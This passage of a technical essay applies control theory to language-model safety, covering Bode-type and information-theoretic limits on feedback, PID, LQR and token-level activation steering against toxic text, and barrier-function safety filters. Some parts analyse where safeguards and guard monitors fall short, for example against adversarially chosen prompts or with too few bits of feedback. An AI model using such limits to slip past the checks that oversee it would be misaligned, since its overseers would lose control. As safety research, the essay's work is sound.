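Unstable poles add to the amplification, as in Bode's theorem, even though det S is still 1. Take the loop with S = (z − 1.5)/z over ten steps. The disturbance (1, 1.5, 2.25, ...) grows like the plant's unstable mode, and feedback turns it into (1, 0, 0, ...), which is about 52 times shorter. The smallest singular value is therefore at most about 1/52. Because all ten singular values multiply to 1, the other nine multiply to at least about 52, which gives them a geometric mean of at least about 1.55. As the number of steps increases, this mean approaches 1.5, the size of the unstable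 pole.

### Nonlinear loops and entropy

The volume argument also works without linearity, as long as the correction adds to the disturbance. Let the error at step t be

y(t) = d(t) + g(y(1), ..., y(t−1)),

where g can be any function of the earlier errors and can change from step to step. It could represent a neural network, or a rule that does nothing until a score crosses a threshold. At each step, the loop shifts one number by an amount that depends only on earlier numbers. Sliding the cards of a deck sideways has the same effect on the deck, which changes shape and keeps its volume. So a nonlinear loop can't squeeze all the possible disturbances into a smaller set of errors either. It can, however, treat large and small disturbances differently, so no single list of singular values describes it.

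In information theory, the differential entropy h of a random quantity is, loosely, the logarithm of the volume of the region where it usually falls. For a quantity spread evenly over a region of volume V, h is exactly log₂ V. Because the loop preserves volume, the sequence of errors has the same entropy as the sequence of disturbances.

Iglesias and Zang (2002), in *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, connected this with the classical theorem by showing that in a linear loop, Bode's integral corresponds to the difference between the entropy rates (the entropy per step) of the system's input and output. The difference is zero if the open loop is stable in a strong sense. Entropy, unlike a frequency response, is also defined for nonlinear systems, and Iglesias and Zang published a nonlinear extension in 2003.

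*Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005) applies the approach to loops in which the controller receives its measurements through a channel of limited capacity. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, 2022) traces this work from Bode onward and describes a difficulty in continuous time, where a random signal has no differential entropy. Language models avoid that problem because they work in discrete steps.

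### A minimum error for every controller

*Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) removed most of the remaining restrictions. Its theorem allows the controller and the plant to be any causal functions, including random ones, and the disturbance to have any continuous distribution. It assumes only that the loop as a whole is strictly causal and that the disturbance is independent of the loop's initial state.

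The proof is short. The error at step k is e(k) = d(k) + z(k), where z(k) is the correction as it reaches the output. Since z(k) depends on earlier errors, and those depend on earlier disturbances, z(k) is ultimately a function of the past alone. To somebody who knows the past, the correction is just a known number added to d(k). Adding a known number moves a distribution without making it narrower, so the entropy of the error given the past equals the entropy of the disturbance given the past. Knowing the past never increases entropy on average. It follows that

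h(e(k)) ≥ h(d(k) | earlier disturbances).

Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian, or bell curve, has the highest entropy. An error with this much entropy must therefore have an average square of at least

2^(2h) / (2πe),

where h is the right-hand side of the inequality above and the e in the denominator is the number 2.718. The largest possible error is at least 2^h/2.

In the earlier example of a drifting disturbance with Gaussian shocks, the minimum variance is 1, which a simple linear loop already achieves. No amount of training would let a neural network reduce it further. Fang and Zhu make this point about learned controllers in general. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, but the bound applies to all of those functions.

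The entropy formula sometimes gives a minimum variance lower than any controller can achieve. If the shocks in the same example are uniform rather than Gaussian, it gives only 0.70. A simpler argument still gives 1, because a controller that relies on the past can do no better than predict the next disturbance and subtract the prediction, which leaves the variance of the unpredictable part. This argument also covers quantities with only a few possible values, such as a "safe" or "unsafe" label. The entropy formula gives a useless minimum of zero for these, because their differential entropy is, by the usual convention, minus infinity.

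These results all imply that feedback cannot cancel what is unpredictable when the controller acts. This limit does not depend on frequencies, linearity or the design of the controller. In Perrier's toy model of training, for example, the noise ξ is new at every update, so no choice of updates can reduce the variance of the weights below that of the noise.

Some published work on steering explicitly makes the required assumption. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a controller that decides at each token, partly at random, whether to steer the model. The paper's analysis assumes a linear response to steering, plus a disturbance whose expected value is zero given everything that has happened so far. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the long-run variance of the tracking error is at most a constant times the variance of the disturbance. By the argument above, if the disturbance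 is unpredictable and adds to the error, no controller can reduce the error's variance below that of the disturbance.

For a real language model, the random choice of each token is a natural candidate for such a disturbance. The software draws the token after the controller has acted, and nobody can predict the draw from the earlier text. The fit is imperfect because steering changes the probabilities from which the software draws, so it may also change the disturbance.

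Fang and Zhu also show that a controller reaches the limit for the average squared error only if the error is Gaussian and contains no information about the past. Developers could use this as a test. If the harm scores that remain after correction still help to predict later ones, the controller has not used all the information from the past, and a better one may exist.

Unstable plants raise the minimum error. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), Fang and Zhu consider a linear plant under any stabilizing causal controller. The minimum root-mean-square error is the previous minimum multiplied by the magnitudes of all the unstable poles. With one pole at 1.5 and independent Gaussian shocks of variance 1, the error variance can't fall below 1.5², or 2.25. The loop with L = 1.5/(z − 1.5) leaves a variance of 3.25. Reducing the gain to give L = 0.83/(z −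 1.5) reaches the minimum, and the loop then amplifies every frequency by a factor of 1.5.

### Disturbances that an adversary chooses

Attackers do not choose their prompts by rolling dice, so an average over random disturbances may be the wrong measure for a safeguard. There are similar limits for the worst case. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) considers a controller that does not know exactly how its plant behaves. The plant is about as simple as possible:

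x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The state x starts at zero and should stay there, u is the correction, and the disturbance w can be anything between −1 and 1. The controller knows only that a lies between −Δ and Δ.

An adversary needs only two moves. The controller applies its first correction with no information about a, and the adversary adds a disturbance of size 1 with the same sign, which leaves the state at least 1 from zero. Because x started at zero, a has had no effect yet, so the controller must also choose its second correction without information about a. Whatever that correction is, either a = Δ or a = −Δ pushes the state in the same direction, and the adversary adds another disturbance of size 1 that way. The state ends up at least 1 + Δ from zero.

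A controller that knew a could cancel the term ax(t) at every step and never let the state go beyond 1. Not knowing a therefore adds Δ to the worst deviation. Randomizing the corrections doesn't help. The expected worst deviation is still at least 1 + Δ, even if the adversary fixes all the disturbances in advance and knows only the controller's strategy, not its random choices. An attacker who has studied a safeguard is in a similar position to this adversary. The safeguard's designers, however, know much less about how a language model will respond than the controller in this example knows about its plant.

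### Information that arrives in advance

The bounds become weaker if the controller learns something about a disturbance before it takes effect. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, worked out by how much. Their controller receives a preview of the disturbance through a channel of limited capacity. If the signals settle into a steady statistical pattern, the new limit differs from Bode's only by a constant, the rate at which information comes through the channel. For a preview of R bits per step, the average of log₂|S| can fall to

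Σ log₂|pᵢ| − R,

where the sum runs over the unstable poles. Martins and colleagues also derive a lower bound, based on entropy rates, for signals that never settle down.

One bit of preview can halve the largest possible error. Suppose each disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the past. Without a preview, the best correction is zero, and the error can be as large as 1. If the controller receives one bit giving the disturbance's sign, it can subtract 0.5 from a positive disturbance or add 0.5 to a negative one, and the error is never larger than 0.5. A second bit halves the maximum error again. With unlimited information, the controller can cancel the disturbance completely, as an ideal feedforward controller does.

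For language models, this distinguishes forecasting from buffering. A monitor that forecasts harm from the text so far, like the one in *Predict, Don't React*, has no preview in the theorem's sense. The bounds already assume that the controller makes the best possible use of the past, so a good forecast moves the system closer to the limit without changing the limit. A buffer like the one in *CARE* does change the limit, because the guard reads tokens held back from the user before they can do any harm, but the user has to wait longer for the output.

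A report on the disturbance adds less if it arrives too late. In a loop with a perfect sensor, the controller can already calculate earlier disturbances from its own past corrections and the errors it measures.

### How many bits a controller needs

The sum over unstable poles appears again in the data-rate theorem, which concerns the amount of information that a controller needs to stabilize a plant. Wan and colleagues credit Nair and Evans with proving in 2000 that a linear plant can be stabilized with coarsely rounded measurements if and only if the data rate exceeds

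Σ log₂|pᵢ| bits per step.

In *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels*, Yüksel (2018) lists several other groups that reached similar results and gives versions for noisy channels. If the channel's capacity is below the sum, no combination of measurement encoding and controller can make the system settle into a stable long-run pattern.

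Suppose a plant has one pole at 1.5 and the controller can locate the state only to within some interval. After one step, the interval is 1.5 times as wide. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts contains the state. To keep the interval from growing, 2^R must be at least 1.5, so the controller needs an average of at least 0.585 bits per step.

A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" sends at most one bit per check. If it checks after every 20 tokens and is the controller's only source of information, the loop cannot contain an error that more than doubles between checks, which corresponds to growth of about 3.5% per token. A guard that rarely raises an alarm sends even less information. If it flags 1% of passages, each label carries at most 0.08 bits on average, and the loop cannot contain an error that grows by more than about 6% between checks. A numerical score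 would carry more information than a label, unless its extra digits were just noise. These limits matter only if errors in a model's replies do grow in this way, and a system may also be able to stop the growth by discarding a bad passage and starting again.

Martins and Dahleh combined the two uses of the sum in one inequality. In a loop whose measurements pass through a channel of capacity C, the total suppression, meaning the part of the average of log₂|S| that comes from frequencies where |S| is below 1, is at most

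C − Σ log₂|pᵢ|.

The controller must use some of its information to keep the plant stable, and only the remainder can reduce disturbances. If the controller has one bit per step and the plant has a pole at 1.5, the remainder is 0.415 bits per step, which is enough to halve errors on at most 41.5% of frequencies.

Yüksel extends the connection to nonlinear plants in which the correction is added to the next state. Yüksel replaces the sum over poles with the average rate at which the plant's own motion expands small volumes. The channel's capacity must be at least this rate, and for a suitable linear system the result reduces to Bode's integral. Activation steering, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, has a similar additive form. But Yüksel's theorem also requires that two different states never lead to the same next state, which may not be true of a language model. The bound can also be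 weak. For example, a plant that doubles errors in one direction and halves them in another leaves volumes unchanged, so the bound is zero, although the growing direction alone needs one bit per step.

Experiments on the memory of language models suggest that such minimums may lie far from the point where real systems fail. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) treats an agent's memory as a channel that carries information from one step to the next. Guo and Guo gave models logs of events in which services gained and lost permission to write to a database, then asked whether a particular service could write now. The balanced accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 0.83 after 8 events to 0.48 after 256, which is about the level of guessing.

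The researchers then had this model maintain a summary of the current permissions in at most 256 tokens. The theoretical minimum memory, in bits, was far below every budget they tested, but the model's accuracy still fell to chance after 256 events. Its final summaries used only 171 tokens and mentioned the relevant service and database in 8 of 80 cases, because the model dropped entries it classified as inactive and never restored them. When the model only had to read one event at a time and a fixed rule updated the record, accuracy after 256 events was 0.80.

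## The case that better steering controllers can lower the cost

A theoretical limit restricts only controllers that are already close to it, and most activation steering probably isn't. The usual method adds the same vector at the same strength to every token of every reply, including replies that were already fine. If this makes a model less fluent or less knowledgeable, the cause may be a crude controller rather than a theoretical limit. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test this by replacing constant steering with standard controllers from engineering and measuring how much each one degrades the model.

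### Steering vectors as proportional control

A steering vector is the difference between two averages. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (1, 4) on harmless prompts and (3, 4) on harmful ones. The steering vector would be (−2, 0), and adding it to the harmful prompts' activations would bring their average to (1, 4). Individual prompts could still miss that target, since a harmful prompt at (4, 4) would end up short of it at (2, 4), and one at (2, 4) would end up past it at (0, 4).

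Nguyen and colleagues observe that control engineers would call this difference an error, the set-point minus the average measurement. Multiplying the error by a fixed strength and adding the result to the activation is proportional control, and they show that three popular methods fit this description. Activation Addition adds the difference vector. Directional Ablation removes the activation's component along that vector. Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) also adds the vector, but recomputes it at each layer after steering the layers before.

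To find out what proportional control leaves behind, they track the average error e(k) between paired harmless and harmful prompts from layer to layer. A layer is nonlinear, but for small changes it acts roughly like a matrix A(k): moving its input by δ moves its output by A(k)δ. If u(k) is the vector added to the harmful prompts' activations at layer k, then

e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k).

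The first term is the error that the layer passes on, and the second is the effect of steering. The third, w(k), is a disturbance caused by differences between prompts. The size of the error and the strength of the layer's response both vary from pair to pair, and when they are correlated, their combined effect doesn't average out.

Proportional steering sets u(k) = K_p e(k). In one dimension, with a constant disturbance w and the same response a at every layer, the error settles at

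w / (1 − a(1 − K_p)).

With a = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the error without steering is 1. A gain of 0.5 reduces it to 0.18, and a gain of 1 reduces it to 0.1. Higher gains reduce it further but make the error oscillate before it settles, and the loop becomes unstable above a gain of 2.11. Even at that limit, the remaining error would be 0.05, half of w.

### Adding the integral and derivative terms

PID steering replaces the proportional rule with

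u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + ... + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)],

where r(k) is the difference of averages at layer k, which is the error e(k) above. Once the error is gone, the sum in the second term supplies a steady push that offsets the disturbance.

Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which the loop with the first two terms is stable. Let M be the most by which any layer can stretch a change in its input, h the size of the integral gain, and q the largest factor by which the error can grow from one layer to the next under the proportional term alone. The condition is

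q + Mh < 1.

In the example with a = 0.9 and K_p = 0.5, q is 0.45, so the integral gain must stay below 0.61.

The condition is exactly right for that one-dimensional example. In a real model, A is a large matrix that differs between layers. The published proof for this case contains a sign error, and the condition can fail. For example, if each layer reverses the error, with a = −0.5, K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.1, then q + Mh is only 0.3, but the integral term pushes the wrong way and the error grows by about 4% per layer. Such reversals may be rare along the direction that matters, since Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that the errors at different layers of an unsteered model point roughly the same way.

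The integral term is also subject to Bode's theorem. With a = 0.9 and K_p = 1, the sensitivity of the proportional loop is (z − 0.9)/z, the same as in the earlier example of a loop that helps against drift. Adding K_i = 0.5 reduces the sensitivity to a constant disturbance to zero, but raises the sensitivity to a disturbance that repeats every six layers from 0.95 to 1.73. The integral term therefore helps if the disturbance hardly changes between layers, but does harm if it fluctuates.

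Integral control typically overshoots, and Nguyen and colleagues show this drawback in plots of the error for a randomly initialized 150-layer model and the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term made it dip far below zero before returning, and adding the derivative term made the dip much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in their linear model, the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger.

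If no change in a layer's input can move its output in some direction, no vector added at the input can offset a disturbance in that direction. The integral term can cancel the rest of the disturbance exactly, but only if A and w settle to constant values. Every layer of a real model has different weights, so the correction needed keeps changing and the integral term always lags behind it.

### What PID steering achieved against toxic text

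Nguyen and colleagues added PID steering to Mean-AcT and tested it on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings, many of which lead models to write toxic text. They used a classifier to identify toxic continuations. They also measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

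| Model | Method | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Activation Addition | 3.96 | 14.69 | 53.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.68 | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | PID steering | 0.51 | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Activation Addition | 5.57 | 9.71 | 65.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.21 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
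| Llama3-8B | PID steering | 0.72 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID steering cut toxicity about eightfold on both models, as measured by the classifier. When measured by a language model instead, toxicity was higher and fell by a smaller factor, from 13.4% to 2.9% on Gemma2-2B.

Activation Addition is the best evidence that crude controllers reduce quality more than necessary. On Llama3-8B, it raised perplexity more than PID steering did and barely reduced toxicity. The case for the integral and derivative terms is weaker, because Mean-AcT had already achieved most of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma2-2B, PID steering removed slightly more toxicity than Mean-AcT but did slightly worse on the other two measures, which is a different point on the same tradeoff. On Llama3-8B, it did better than Mean-AcT on all three measures, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. It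 did worse on a fourth measure, the perplexity of the model's own replies as scored by another model (6.08 against 5.71).

The effect of the gains roughly matched the theory. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. High integral gains sometimes made results worse, especially without a proportional term, but adding a small derivative term fixed this.

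### Feedback from the actual activation

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that PID steering computes its control signals offline and is therefore, in effect, open loop. PID steering calculates u(k) from errors averaged over a set of training prompts, then applies the same vectors to every user's prompt. In the example with two activations, the prompts at (4, 4) and (2, 4) would still get the same push. Of the three proportional methods, only Directional Ablation adapts to the prompt, because the amount it removes depends on the activation.

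The objection seems right, and it affects which limits apply. Running the training prompts reveals the average disturbance at each layer, so Bode's theorem doesn't stop an offline method from cancelling it. But only a measurement during use can reveal how far an unusual prompt's activations are from the target.

Skifstad and colleagues' own controller, A-LQR, takes that measurement. It is named after the linear quadratic regulator, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. At each layer k, the controller projects the current activation z(k) onto the steering direction v(k), a vector of length 1, to get a number called the feature strength. The target b(k) is the length of the original steering vector multiplied by λ, a setting the user chooses.

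The controller tries to minimize a total cost, which in one dimension is

the sum over all layers of Q × (error)² + R × (push)².

A large Q demands accuracy, and a large R demands gentle intervention. Suppose one layer remains, the current error is x, and the next error will be ax + u. The cost is then lowest when

u = −aQx/(Q + R).

If Q and R are equal, the push removes half of the error that would otherwise arrive. For earlier layers, the algorithm works backwards from the last layer and adds up what an error would cost in every layer still to come. It therefore spends little effort on an error that later layers would shrink anyway. The result is a gain matrix K(k) for each layer and the rule

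u(k) = [b(k) − v(k)·z(k)] K(k)v(k).

The expression in brackets is the measured shortfall. It makes the push large when the activation is far short of the target, zero when it is on target, and negative when it has overshot. The direction of the push, K(k)v(k), does not depend on the prompt.

A-LQR computes its gain matrices once, because recomputing them for each prompt would be slow. This works only if a layer responds to different prompts in similar ways, which Skifstad and colleagues call local linearity. They compared the responses of Gemma-2-2B's layers at 50 different activations, using a score that equals 1 when the strongest directions of response match exactly. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. Even for prompts about the same topic, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers. The linear model is therefore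 quite rough there, and the controller depends on feedback to correct the resulting errors.

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on the error. If d(k) is the distance between the activation and a reference path through the layers, then

d(k) ≤ G(k,1)d(1) + Σ G(k,i+1)[ε(i) + L(i)d(i)²/2],

where the sum runs over the layers before k. G is the factor by which the controlled layers stretch or shrink an earlier deviation. The term ε(i) appears because the reference path is an average that no single prompt follows exactly, and L(i) measures how sharply layer i departs from linearity. If the controlled layers shrink deviations fast enough, old errors fade and the bound stays small.

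This falls short of a safety guarantee. The researchers estimated L from sampled runs, so an unusual prompt could exceed the estimate. The theorem assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, but the deployed rule responds only to the part along v(k). The bound also applies to activations, which are only a proxy for harmful text. Still, the deviation stayed within the bound in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. On adversarial prompts the bound became looser, but tracking remained stable.

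### What A-LQR achieved

Skifstad and colleagues repeated the toxicity test on eight models, this time measuring the perplexity of the generated text. The table gives each figure for five of the models, before and after steering.

| Model | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5 → 53.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 → 0.12 | 8.96 → 22.35 | 66.5 → 65.2 |
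| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0 → 67.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 79.4 → 78.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.61 → 8.83 | 82.5 → 82.8 |

These reductions are much larger than those of PID steering, and the loss of fluency seems to be smaller in larger models. Perplexity rose by 37% on the smallest model in the table and by 3% on the largest. Skifstad and colleagues could not explain the very poor result on Qwen-2.5-3B.

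In the same test, the offline version of PID steering left 0.86% of replies toxic on Gemma-2-2B, more than the 0.51% that Nguyen and colleagues had reported, and had no benefit on Qwen-2.5-14B. But its replies were more fluent. Their perplexity on Gemma-2-2B was 8.20, lower than without steering and lower than A-LQR's 12.26. Someone who values fluency more than removing the last half a percent of toxic replies might prefer it.

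Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that uses the same live measurements as A-LQR, to separate the benefit of measuring during use from the benefit of the quadratic cost. They compared the two on highly toxic prompts and measured repetition by the share of unique word pairs in the text. On Llama-3-8B, with a mild target, the live PID controller cut toxicity from 39.7% to 15.0%, while A-LQR cut it to 19.2%, and the PID controller's text was also less repetitive. With more demanding targets, A-LQR did better, cutting toxicity to 1.3% with 55% of word pairs unique. The PID controller reached 2.7% with 54% unique, and pushing it further made its text incoherent. On Gemma-2-2B, the PID controller's lowest toxicity was below A-LQR's (0.4% against 1.0%), with slightly less repetition. Much of the improvement over older methods may therefore come from live feedback of any kind.

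Truthfulness was harder to improve without lowering general performance. Skifstad and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and calculated a score by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. A-LQR raised this score from 48.6% to 67.8% on Gemma-2-2B and from 55.3% to 84.7% on Qwen-2.5-32B. But MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4% on Qwen-2.5-32B and from 78.8% to 71.7% on Qwen-2.5-14B. The gains may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers built the steering directions from a multiple-choice version of the same TruthfulQA questions they tested on.

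### Controllers that work from token to token

PID steering and A-LQR act across layers within the computation of a single token, while Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), the controller in *Right Token, Right Time*, acts across tokens. CLABS steers at a fixed strength and selects only which tokens to steer, on the theory that many tokens need no correction and steering them just damages the text.

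At each token t, CLABS projects the activation at one middle layer onto the steering direction and calculates how far it falls short of a target, measured in standard deviations. This shortfall is the error e(t). The controller also keeps a running average of past errors,

E(t) = (1 − β)E(t−1) + βe(t),

where a smaller β means a longer memory. It then steers the token with probability

p(t) = p₀ + κ_p e(t) + κ_i E(t),

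cut off at 0 and 1. The researchers adjust p₀ so that the share of steered tokens matches a chosen budget.

Since each push affects later measurements, the loop could become unstable. The analysis assumes that a fraction φ of the current alignment carries over to the next token and that steering a token adds g. The loop is then stable if

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β,

with a = φ − gκ_p. The first condition stops the proportional term from reversing the error. The second caps the integral gain, and the cap depends on the memory. Take φ = 0.8 and gκ_p = 0.3, so that a is 0.5. With β = 1, which means no memory beyond the current token, gκ_i must stay below 1.5. With β = 0.2, a memory of about five tokens, it can go up to 13.5.

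The longer memory makes the controller respond more slowly. When a lasting error appears, the running average with β = 0.2 reflects only 20% of it after one token and 67% after five. A reply that suddenly turns toxic could produce several bad words before the integral term responded fully, though the proportional term reacts at once. But the slow average also filters out rapid fluctuations. If the error alternates between 1 and −1, the average swings only between about 0.11 and −0.11. This helps because a controller that acts a step late tends to make alternating errors worse.

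Because old errors fade from the running average, it can't fully remove a constant error the way a true integral can. Once the error is steady, E equals e, and the integral term acts as extra proportional gain. In the example above, if p₀ is zero and the text would fall one standard deviation short of the target without steering, the proportional term alone leaves 0.4 of that error. Adding an integral term with gκ_i = 0.5 reduces it to 0.2, and the highest stable gain reduces it to 0.014. That gain would be useless in practice, because tiny changes in the average would switch the steering fully on or off.

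The same cut-off raises a doubt about the stability result, which holds only while p(t) stays strictly between 0 and 1. In the experiments κ_p was 1, so an error of one standard deviation would move the probability by 1, its full range. Variation of that size is normal by definition, so the controller probably hits the cut-off often. The paper describes its result as a certificate for the linear approximation, not for the real decoding process.

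The experiments suggest that using feedback to choose which tokens to steer reduces the damage from steering. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers steered half of all tokens against toxicity and varied only how they chose those tokens. Perplexity without steering was 8.4.

| How the controller chose tokens | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
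| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Feedback doubled the effect of steering and removed most of its side effects, with the same number of pushes at the same strength. Most of the benefit came from reacting to the current error, and memory added a little. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in models that write by repeatedly revising a whole passage, where feedback met its target more often than constant steering of the same average strength and corrupted fewer outputs.

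### The costs that remain

Light steering can cause too little reduction in output quality to detect. When CLABS steered 20% of tokens against toxicity while Gemma 2 2B answered ordinary instructions, perplexity was 22.8, against 23.0 without steering. Steering 80% of tokens raised it to 26.5, and steering every token raised it to 41.2. The loss also depends on what the controller steers towards. When CLABS steered the model towards expressing fear, two AI judges preferred its replies less often than the unsteered ones at every steering budget, choosing them in only 41% and 43% of comparisons at 80%. Some of that loss comes from the goal itself, since a fearful answer to a practical question is a worse answer no matter how good the controller is.

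Better controllers can also use more computation. A-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second on one graphics card, while adding a vector caused no slowdown. A-LQR's gain matrices also took up 2 GB of memory, compared with 9.6 GB for the model. CLABS adds almost no computation. Both methods need tuning by hand or on held-out data, and Skifstad and colleagues found that raising Q soon made the text incoherent.

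These results support the view that poor controllers caused much of the cost of steering. Constant steering was far from any theoretical limit, and using live measurements improved the best achievable trade-off on several models. But strong steering still has a cost with every controller, and these tests provide little evidence about side effects on other behaviours.

The remaining side effects are not evidence for a waterbed effect either. Bode's theorem applies to the quantity the loop controls, which here is the strength of a feature across layers or tokens. Perplexity and exam scores are different quantities, and they may worsen simply because a large push moves activations away from those that occurred in training. To look for a waterbed effect, researchers would have to measure whether fast-changing errors in the steered feature grow as slow ones shrink.

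## The case that safety filters can guarantee safe generation

On one view, a system is safe if it never leaves a permitted set of states, no matter how much it moves around inside the set. How much a feedback loop shrinks or enlarges disturbances may then be the wrong measure of safety. If text is harmful only when its harm score exceeds 10, a score that varies between 2 and 8 is as acceptable as one that stays at 5. A chatbot with a very low average score is still unsafe if one reply in a thousand contains instructions for making a nerve agent.

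Control engineers enforce such limits with safety filters. A safety filter leaves another controller's action unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps the system inside the permitted set. Unlike the input and output filters described earlier, it comes with a proof that, if certain conditions hold, the system never leaves the set.

### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which measures the margin of safety. It is positive inside the permitted set, zero on the boundary and negative outside, so the safe set consists of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. A filter that waited for h to reach zero might act too late. The standard condition therefore limits how fast the margin can shrink:

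dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Near the boundary h is small, so the margin may shrink only slowly, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. A system that starts inside the set and always meets this condition stays inside. For h to count as a control barrier function, some available correction must satisfy the condition at every state in the set.

For a system that moves in steps, the condition becomes

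h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − s)h(x(t)),

where s is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes s as a tuning parameter. At s = 1 the filter permits any move that ends inside the set, and values near zero make it intervene early.

Suppose s = 0.5 and x is a harm score with a limit of 10, so h = 10 − x. The score starts at 4, and each new token would raise it by 2. The filter checks each token before it takes effect and can reduce the increase.

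| Step | Margin before | Largest permitted rise | Correction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 9.75 |

The score approaches 10 but never reaches it. With s = 1, the filter would do nothing until the score reached 10 and then cancel every further rise. With s = 0.1, it would cut the first rise from 2 to 0.6, although the score was still far from the limit. If the score alternated between 4 and 6, the filter with s = 0.5 would never act. The integral controller in the first section doubled an alternating disturbance because it responded to every deviation, including harmless ones.

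With many dimensions, the condition on the control u usually takes the form a·u ≥ b, where a and b depend on the current state. If u₀ is the control that the system would otherwise apply, the smallest correction gives

u = u₀ + max(0, (b − a·u₀)/|a|²) a.

The correction is zero if u₀ already meets the condition. Otherwise, it moves u₀ in the direction a just far enough to meet the condition. This takes little computation, but the correction can become arbitrarily large as a approaches zero, which happens where the control has almost no effect on the margin.

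### Controlling only the first token

Researchers have applied barrier functions at several stages of a language model's computation. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes an add-on filter that intervenes when the model chooses its next token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) intervene earlier by adding a token before the prompt and using a controller to change that token's activations as they pass through the layers. Attention carries the added token's influence to the last token, whose final activations determine the next token.

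To prove anything about this, they treat the model's depth as continuous time, so that each token's activations move smoothly along the surface of an ellipsoid. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and the barrier h is a threshold γ minus that score. The controller sets the velocity of the first token, whose position in turn affects the velocity of the last one. It can therefore change how fast the margin shrinks only after a lag, much as a car's brakes change its speed before they change its position. Silvestre and colleagues handle this with a second margin,

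h₁ = dh/dt + αh,

and require the controller to keep h₁ from falling below zero. If h and h₁ both start at zero or above, both stay there.

The theorem by Silvestre and colleagues needs two main conditions. Some small movement of the last token must change the classifier's score, both near the boundary and beyond it. The first token must also be able to move the last one in any direction. They argue that the second condition holds for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, which would make nearly any smooth classifier a valid barrier.

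The "almost every" result applies to each state separately. The exceptional weights may differ from state to state, so every choice of weights could be exceptional at some state. Similarly, almost every number p differs from any particular number y, but every p between 0 and 1 equals some y in that range. A developer would therefore have to check a particular model's weights across all the states it might visit.

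Silvestre and colleagues tested no model and left the design of the controller for later work. Their theorem also covers only the computation of a single token. For each further token, the model starts again with a longer text, and the new starting state must lie in the safe set.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A trajectory can satisfy the barrier condition and still come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the classifier could make it unsafe. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, who also point out the problem with "almost every", add a minimum margin ε and a larger target margin h_c to the first-token method. They define a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

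V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. The controller must then satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where β sets the speed of recovery. In their experiment γ was 0.5, ε was 0.1, h_c was 0.3 and β was 2. At a margin of 0.2, the condition requires the margin to grow by at least 0.115 per unit of time, whereas an ordinary barrier would still let it shrink. At a margin of 0.4, the new condition permits a decline of up to 0.283.

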